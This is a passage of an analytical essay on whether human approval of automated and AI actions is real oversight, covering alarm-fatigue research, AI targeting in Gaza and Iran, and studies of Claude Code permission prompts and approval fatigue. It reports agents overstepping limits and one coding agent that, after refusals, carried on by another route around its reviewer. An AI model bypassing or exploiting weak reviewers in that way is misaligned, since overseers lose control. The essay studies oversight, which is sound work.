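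The study can't establish that the unhelpful alarms caused the delays, because it was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the severity of the children's illnesses. A nurse may also have had good reason not to hurry to a baby whose wriggling kept setting off the monitor. Other evidence was scarce in 2016, when *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* found only two studies that linked heavier exposure to alarms with slower responses.

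Bonafide's team later filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond, but less than one minute when the alarm mattered. Bonafide concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. They presumably drew on what they knew about each child.

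That gap may be somewhat exaggerated. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as important mainly if it led to treatment or a consultation. If the later study used the same rule, a problem that resolved itself before a slow nurse arrived would probably have counted as unimportant. Nurses with less than a year of experience also responded faster than their colleagues, as one would expect if nurses learn on the job that most alarms can wait.

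### Ignoring, matching and checking

People respond less strongly to warnings after repeated false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz described it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, drawing on experiments in which he warned people of an electric shock and then called it off. They reacted with less fear to the next warning.

When false alarms are frequent, people usually answer fewer alarms rather than ignoring them all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. About 10% took an all-or-none approach.

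Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and wants to be right as often as possible. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, ignoring all of them beats matching by the same margin but misses every danger. Matching may be a compromise for people who are reluctant to ignore every alarm.

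*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested how people respond to alarms when they can check them and when they cannot. In the first of its four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected the product. They could not verify the alarms. The detector stayed the same, but the base rate of faults varied so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

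In the second experiment, a new group of students could open a menu and inspect the product, which took about eight seconds and always revealed the right answer. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked almost all of them, and nobody ignored 90% of them. Most students still checked when it took about 14 seconds. But when the team added another task in the fourth experiment, it found that the benefit of checking depended on how busy the students were.

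Checking also reduced the number of supply orders students filled. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, they filled about 61 when they could check and about 75 when they could not. The students worked for an hour or so at most, for pay that depended on their score, and someone who does this every day might be less patient.

### Rare targets

People who examine every case without waiting for an alarm, such as baggage screeners or reviewers who read each proposal looking for a bad one, also do worse when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

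Some of those misses may have come from responding too quickly. Searchers in a later experiment caught mistakes of this kind when they had the chance to correct their last answer. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs among professionals who are in no hurry to respond. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, than in that session, where half the cases showed cancer.

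Whether people spot a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably stops a familiar kind of mistake could therefore still miss an unfamiliar one.

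A higher threshold would explain some of these misses, since people who expect to find nothing need stronger evidence and may stop looking sooner. Lapses of attention also seem to matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. Telling people how serious a miss would be might lower their threshold, but it won't necessarily keep their attention on the task for an entire shift. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn," although planted test targets can reduce it.

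### Why air traffic controllers were different

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records around 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. The share of false alerts varied from 28% to 58% across centers, but they found no evidence that controllers at centers with more false alerts missed more true ones or answered them later. Those controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but the extra unanswered alerts were apparently false.

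The alerts were true much more often than those on the hospital ward. Even at the worst center, 42% of alerts were true, while only 1% of the ward alarms called for action. In the laboratory study by Getty and colleagues, people still responded quickly when 39% of warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

Controllers also judged the danger from their own view of the traffic, and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A controller who didn't respond to an alert therefore hadn't necessarily neglected it. An earlier American study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

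Unlike controllers, whose main job is watching traffic, pilots have to do it while flying. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, gave student pilots a flight-like tracking task and a display that warned of nearby aircraft. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less and their tracking improved. They had shifted their effort to the task where it did more good, much as Manzey's students did when they could not check the alarms.

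The 2009 result may not hold where a much larger share of alerts are false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports on a system in West African upper airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of them false. Controllers there had other, accurate tools for anticipating conflicts, but an alert gave them almost no reason to check for one.

### When yes becomes the learned response

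An approval gate that stops a system before every action is less informative than any of these alarms. It flags every proposal, good or bad, so its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell the two apart, is zero. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, then one request in 1,000 should be refused, and the reviewer can identify it only by examining the proposals.

Like the Patriot crews, the reviewer soon learns that careful checks rarely find anything. At that base rate, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 proposals are all good. If the reviewer later approves a bad proposal, the harm may appear much later or somewhere else, so even a mistake may not change what the reviewer has learned. The reviewer gets into the habit of saying yes, although nobody designed the requests to have that effect.

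Approval gates are only partly comparable to alarms. A person can ignore an alarm and keep working, but ignoring an approval request holds up the work, and approving it quickly is the easiest way to get the work moving again. A time-limited veto is more like an alarm because the action goes ahead if the person does nothing.

The controllers, and probably the Philadelphia nurses, could safely ignore many alarms because they knew things the alarms didn't convey. A reviewer who knows the work well may have the same advantage, but one who sees only the request and the system's own account of it is more like the students in Manzey's first experiment, who had no way to check an alarm. A way to check requests would probably help such a reviewer, but few real proposals can be checked by a test that takes eight seconds and is always right.

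## How much time does a real veto need?

When each proposal takes minutes to check, the number of proposals can matter as much as the reviewer's skill.

Suppose an automated system sends one reviewer 600 proposals in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. A real check takes four minutes, because the reviewer has to open a file, consult a second source and work out whether the two agree. At that rate, one person can check 120 proposals in a shift, and the other 480 go through unread unless the employer adds four more reviewers.

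| Proposals per shift | Time for each | Share one reviewer can check | Reviewers needed to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| 600 | 48 seconds | 20% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 9.6 seconds | 4% | 25 |

The approval rule is the same in every row. An office that handles 120 proposals a shift has a working approval step. If new software produces five times as many and the office hires nobody, approval becomes a formality for four proposals in five. This can happen without any manager deciding to weaken the approval step, and an auditor who read only the written procedure would find no change.

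If ten of the 600 proposals are bad, a reviewer who checks a random 120 perfectly and approves the rest will catch two on average. The reviewer could catch many more by skimming all 600 and fully checking the suspicious ones, but only if bad proposals look suspicious at a glance.

Overload is easier to notice at an approval gate, because unread proposals pile up and a manager can see the backlog. Under a time-limited veto, unread proposals go ahead when the time runs out, so no backlog forms.

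### Experiments on time pressure

Researchers often expect people who are short of time to rely on automation to cope. This was the main hypothesis of *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study of missile strike planning by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues. Relying on a good aid when busy may be sensible, but the important question for a veto is whether people in a hurry still catch the aid's mistakes.

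Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2001 with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, whose cockpit automation needed their consent before it acted. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents. In each descent, either an instruction from air traffic control contained incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Pilots might do worse in ordinary flying, where such conflicts are rarer, because people tend to miss rare problems more often than common ones.

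The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that a controller can redirect to a new target in flight. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawks while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance starts to fall once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

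That threshold may not apply to other work, but if it did, the reviewer with 600 proposals could properly check only 84 in a shift, and the employer would need eight reviewers instead of five. These figures depend on reviewers checking files for eight hours without a break.

When Cummings tested an early decision aid for retargeting Tomahawk missiles, more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the results suggested automation bias. In another of her experiments, each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets before time ran out, with one of four levels of help from the computer. At the highest level, the computer acted unless the participant vetoed the action within a limited time. Participants did best on several measures at that level, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets.

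The time-limited veto has the best average performance, but someone who cared most about never hitting a friend might prefer slower approval, even though more targets would escape. The right choice depends on how bad each kind of failure is, which can't be determined from the drone experiment.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about how long human review lasts in war comes from an article in +972 Magazine, a nonprofit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Early in the war, according to the article, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without checking why it had selected someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

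In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift.

The article put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives examples of people misidentified, such as a man with the same name as a Hamas member or someone who had inherited a phone number. Confirming that the target was male would not catch either error. If the account is right, the officers caught almost none of these mistakes, and spending longer on the same check would not have caught more.

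The evidence for the account is limited. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* notes that it rests on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence. The Guardian published a similar report based on the same six people, so it isn't independent confirmation. The 20-second figure is what one of the six described as normal.

The Israeli military denied that a machine was choosing whom to kill. It said that the data were only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The claim that humans made the decisions is compatible with the allegation, because an officer can make the final decision in 20 seconds. The claim about independent examination contradicts the allegation, but outsiders have no review records to check which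 account is correct.

According to one intelligence officer, bombing on such a scale was easier with Lavender than without it. Years earlier, Cummings (2006) had warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids for weapons could create a "moral buffer," a psychological distance between people and the harm they authorize. A reviewer with that distance might not use more time even if they had it.

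### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States used AI much more openly in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main system was Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. According to Summers's *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026), Maven ran Anthropic's AI model Claude and helped generate and prioritize targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack.

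O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target can be longer because several teams can work at once and much of the work can take place before a war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing the Washington Post, says that officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years, then added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. How long reviewers spent on each target isn't public. Pentagon officials say that commanders decide whether to strike. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress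 lacked the detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes.

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyibah elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports of the number of people killed range from at least 165 to at least 175, and many of the dead were children. In March, Michigan Public (2026) cited an unnamed American official as saying that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The Associated Press (2026) found that by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

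Journalists' accounts of the error are fairly consistent, though much of the information comes from unnamed officials. The site had once been a military facility, and US databases still listed it as one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst flagged changes there in 2019. The note went unseen, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other.

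The role of AI is much less certain. Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Sources told Semafor that humans, rather than AI, were to blame. Officials have not said publicly who or what proposed the site, who approved it, or how long they looked at it. So Minab is good evidence that outdated records can make a review fail, but not that an AI system rushed a person into a wrong approval.

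The Minab case also shows that more time is not always enough. A reviewer who spent four minutes or 40 comparing the target with the official database would have found that the two agreed. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a similar problem. A reviewer at Minab needed evidence that did not depend on the old database entry, such as a recent image examined by someone looking for signs of civilian use.

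A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This is sensible, but the source would also have to be current. The database that listed the school as a military site would apparently have met the bill's requirement.

Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the official databases.

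Someone also has to resolve each flag. Yet Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's civilian-harm team has shrunk from ten people to one. That team may never have reviewed every target, so we can't tell from the cut alone how much review time each strike lost. But better flags will help only if enough people have time to act on them.

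Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. Its witness list included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, and academic and policy researchers, but nobody from the Pentagon. Their testimony is informed argument about the risk, and it doesn't establish how long reviewers in the Iran campaign had.

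*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for the human decision, with waivers and exclusions. Such a rule might stop an officer from approving a whole batch with one click, but it would still allow the 20-second decisions alleged in Gaza.

### The case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want faster decisions. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away while a staff is still debating whether to strike it, and people are hit because of the delay. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators AI gives the United States an advantage in "targeting cycles." The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), testified that wider use of AI had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Iran campaign. He cited a fourfold rise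 in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption, which measure how much AI was used rather than whether the targets were right.

Faster preparation could even give reviewers more time. Suppose a staff used to spend 60 minutes gathering information on a target and four minutes checking it, and AI cuts the gathering time to almost nothing. The staff could now check each target for an hour, or keep the four-minute check and approve 16 times as many. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment who testified at the hearing, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

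More strikes can also cancel out better accuracy. If AI halved the share of wrong targets but allowed four times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes would double. Evidence on accuracy is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but a rise in one campaign can't show that AI caused it.

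The argument for speed is much weaker for a building than for a mobile launcher. The site at Minab was not going to move, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. Giving 1,000 fixed targets four hours of fresh review each would take 100 analysts about a week. That is a lot of work, but planners could have scheduled it before the first strike, when the enemy was not forcing them to hurry.

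### Approving in advance

When there is no time to judge each action, a person can decide beforehand where the system may act, against what, and for how long. Summers describes automated air defenses as completing engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that a person has set. Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, lets a ship's captain define in advance which kinds of track it may engage automatically. The House bill exempts missile defense, presumably because there is too little time for a person to judge each action.

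The chosen area determines how many harmless objects the system will meet. Suppose 200 friendly or civilian aircraft cross the area while the permission is in force, and the system mistakes one in 1,000 for a missile. The chance that it fires on at least one is 18%. Doubling the duration raises the number of aircraft to 400 and the chance to 33%. Over a patch of sea that only two such aircraft cross, the chance is about 0.2%.

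This calculation treats mistakes as independent, but they may not be. In 2003, interference produced a false missile track while Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, and the same interference could have produced others. A person who gives approval in advance therefore needs a way to withdraw it at the first sign that conditions have changed.

The type of target matters because the system has to recognize it without help. A ballistic missile follows a path that few other objects can follow, but whether a building is military depends on who uses it, which a sensor may not detect and a record may get wrong. At Minab, the old classification apparently continued to mark the site as a legitimate target after the children had moved in.

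Some judgments are hard to make in advance for a whole class of cases. Summers writes that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. A lawful strike might still alienate an ally or a community whose cooperation the campaign needs, and that risk can change from week to week. Advance approval works best when the person can foresee the cases well enough to know they would decide nearly all of them the same way.

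The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for similar limits on autonomous weapons, covering types of target, area, duration and scale. Governments are still negotiating. In September, Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft that combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasizes the human role in the use of force (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

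Approval in advance could also help the reviewer with 600 proposals a shift. If 500 of them belong to a routine class that a person can safely approve for the day, the remaining 100 get almost five minutes each, enough for a real check. The 500 still go ahead unread, but someone has considered what could go wrong and set limits on the damage. Someone other than the system has to do the sorting, because a system rewarded for approvals has a reason to label its proposals as routine.

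## What does a low veto rate prove?

Suppose the reviewers in an office have a veto rate of 3%, meaning they refuse 3% of all the proposals an automated system makes and approve the rest. A rate that low has three possible causes, so it doesn't by itself prove that the reviewers are a rubber stamp.

A low veto rate may mean that the proposals are good, possibly because the reviewers would refuse bad ones. A junior lawyer who knows that a partner reads every contract will fix the weak clauses first, so the partner signs nearly everything, but the firm would still be unwise to drop the partner's signature. A low rate may also mean that nobody is really checking, and bad proposals go through along with the good ones. The veto rate can be the same in both cases, even though the veto matters a great deal if the threat of refusal keeps the proposals good and hardly at all if nobody checks.

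### Two reviewers who refuse equally often

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and that two reviewers see all 1,000 and each refuse 30.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals refused | 30 | 30 |
| Veto rate | 3% | 3% |
| Bad proposals refused | 18 | 3 |
| Good proposals refused | 12 | 27 |
| Catch rate (share of bad proposals refused) | 90% | 15% |
| Bad proposals approved | 2 | 17 |

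Reviewer B does better than chance, since 30 random refusals would catch fewer than one bad proposal on average. But B lets through more than eight times as many bad proposals as A, and a manager who saw only the veto rates could not tell the two reviewers apart.

The veto rate limits the maximum share of bad proposals a reviewer can catch. If 60 of the 1,000 proposals were bad, a reviewer who refused 30 caught at most half of them. If only 20 were bad, the same reviewer could have caught all of them or none.

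Now suppose the system learns what A refuses and stops proposing most of it, so that only two of the next 1,000 proposals are bad. If A is as careful as before, A's veto rate will fall to about 1.4%. A's manager might conclude that A had become lax, just when the veto was preventing the most harm. B's refusals would give the system much less incentive to change, because B approves 85% of its bad proposals.

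### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it stops to ask permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Each of these prompts is an approval gate.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. The share of refusals fell by more than half in under five months, but this doesn't show that users became less careful. The agent may have improved, and the prompts that people see had probably changed too. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter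 of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so the approval rates leave out the prompts that these settings prevented.

Anthropic thinks that many users approve prompts by reflex, yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is good evidence that people will refuse Claude when they have something to say. It is weaker evidence that they will recognize danger, because a user can reject a safe plan just to change the approach. Rejecting bad plans may also be one reason the later prompts are mostly fine. If so, the two figures partly reflect users sensibly doing more of their checking at the planning stage.

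Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) rather than 5%. Interrupting the agent is still a veto, though the approval rate doesn't count it. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction, and the next was that Claude was slow or doing too much. These figures show that experienced users are still paying some attention, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions those users catch.

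### A dangerous command among the prompts

To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

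The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so adding them after the classifier as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

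Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in care that comes with repeated requests. But the testers who reached the later prompts may also have included more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, which would help rule this out.

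Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result, though. If every tester had kept to the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, which accounts for only 36 of the 910 misses. The rest must have other causes, which could include habits from earlier work, too little knowledge to recognize the danger, or not caring what happened to a test environment. People also tend to miss rare targets even when they aren't tired.

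### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own projects. Developers have more reason to read a command that might delete their own database, so the study may understate how careful people are at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew. They are "professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in the caption on its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If many couldn't read shell commands well, the study measured their knowledge as much as their attention.

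More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they showed no ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3%, like Claude Code's users in general, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary prompt, which would mean they were inattentive but had some ability to tell the two apart. The classifier's 89% also needs to be compared with how often it blocks harmless actions. In March, an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

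Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default on most of its plans, which lets Claude work longer without interruption. It chose the commands and had built the classifier to block commands of that kind. Willison, an independent developer, agrees that people can't stay safe by approving actions every few steps. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about resisting attacks hidden in web pages and files.

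Even with these caveats, 13.6% is a low catch rate. With a sample this large, chance would shift the figure by only about two percentage points either way, and even if the testers were three times as likely to catch dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still miss more than half. The study is good evidence that ordinary people clicking through prompts miss most obvious dangers, but weak evidence about specialists who review a few important changes a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live ones that customers depend on.

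Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

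### When people refuse more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks. They refused about 27% of all the actions, nine times the rate among Claude Code's users.

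More than a third of the proposals were bad, so a high veto rate was the right response and doesn't show that the participants were nine times as vigilant. The prompts described each action in plain language, the participants had no other work to do, and they made all 18 decisions in an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. Any of these conditions could have helped them do better than Anthropic's testers.

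Participants' catch rate also varied with the kind of action. They blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time but a phone call to the airport only 12% of the time. Many probably thought the call was helpful. Yan counts an action as bad if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the participant wanted it, so some of these "misses" were disagreements about what the assistant should do.

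Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for four types of action, choosing whether to allow each type, forbid it or be asked each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the unrequested actions came up for approval, these participants approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because people who had forbidden an action never saw its prompt, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers separately. But the actions were identical, so a veto rate can evidently fall a lot without the proposals getting any better.

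The participants felt equally in control whichever system they used, including the one that blocked the least. Experts can misjudge their own influence too. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that 50 analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned leanings on 86% of analytical decisions, though more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking reviewers whether they are in charge is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are checking.

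### What practitioners say they do

Some developers admit that they approve requests without reading them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people don't always notice or admit it. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

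Their inattention is at least selective. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves file reads without checking but examines deletions closely could have a tiny veto rate and a high catch rate, as long as the dangerous requests look dangerous.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this selectivity has limits. In its survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and 21% often did so even when the action was reading passwords or other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful developers seem to focus on the finished code, but a command can delete data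 or leak a password without leaving any trace there.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavier users may hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behavior, so they are better evidence that careless approval is common than of how common it is.

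### Prompts that don't show the effect

Reading every approval prompt isn't enough if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 80 reports, a contributing cause was that users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

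Their simplest example is the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever setup.py contains. Similarly, an ordinary build command can run code from a malicious component that someone else wrote, which can then read the user's login keys. To check the action, the reviewer would have to open the script or inspect the component, much as a reviewer at Minab would have needed something other than the old database entry.

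Requests can go effectively unchecked even when a conscientious person reads every one, because that person may catch almost none of the hidden effects. Telling them to concentrate would be useless and a bit unfair.

Zhong and colleagues collected reports of things going wrong, so they can't say how often prompts fail, but they do show why a lack of complaints proves little. In the reports that revealed when the user noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% never did. A reviewer's record can look clean because some mistakes haven't surfaced.

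### Measurements that separate the causes

The most useful measurement is the catch rate on cases where someone already knows the right answer, as with the command that Anthropic planted. Ten such cases would usually be enough to tell Reviewer A from Reviewer B, since A would catch about nine and B one or two. The planted cases need to resemble real bad proposals, including those with hidden effects, or the measured catch rate will be too high. Because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every bad proposal, the tester also has to count refusals of good ones.

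A low catch rate shows that the reviewer isn't checking effectively, however good the proposals are. If the system has had a chance to learn how little the reviewer stops, the threat of refusal is also unlikely to be the reason its proposals are good. A high catch rate shows that the veto works, but not whether the system would behave as well without it. To find out, someone would have to compare what the system proposes when it faces review with what it proposes when it has reason to expect none.

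The effect of a refusal also needs checking. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the limits behind the refusals. In the veto rate, those refusals would count as successes and the lack of further requests would count as a run without bad proposals, even if the agent had bypassed the reviewer.

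Review time is easier to collect, and it is most informative when compared with the difficulty of the review. A person who is checking should take longer over a script that changes 40 files than over a request to list a folder. If both take two seconds, the person almost certainly isn't checking either one. Difficulty has to include the work of finding out what an action will do, because "python3 setup.py" takes a second to read and perhaps ten minutes to check. Long review times are less informative, since a reviewer can spend them on the wrong evidence. Anthropic published no response times for its testers or its users, and Yan's eight seconds is an average, which could combine a quick yes to the calendar entry with a long pause over the bank records.

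Measuring the catch rate at several points in a session can show whether reviewers are tiring. The veto rate alone can't, because it also falls if the agent settles into routine work after a difficult start. Planting the known cases at random moments keeps the comparison fair. If the catch rate drops while the real proposals stay good, the threat of refusal probably wasn't what kept them good, unless the system hasn't detected the drop. If the proposals get worse as the reviewer tires, the threat may well have been keeping them good, although the later work may also just be harder. Seeing either pattern requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey said they log or audit its actions.

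## What happens when a system is rewarded for getting a yes?

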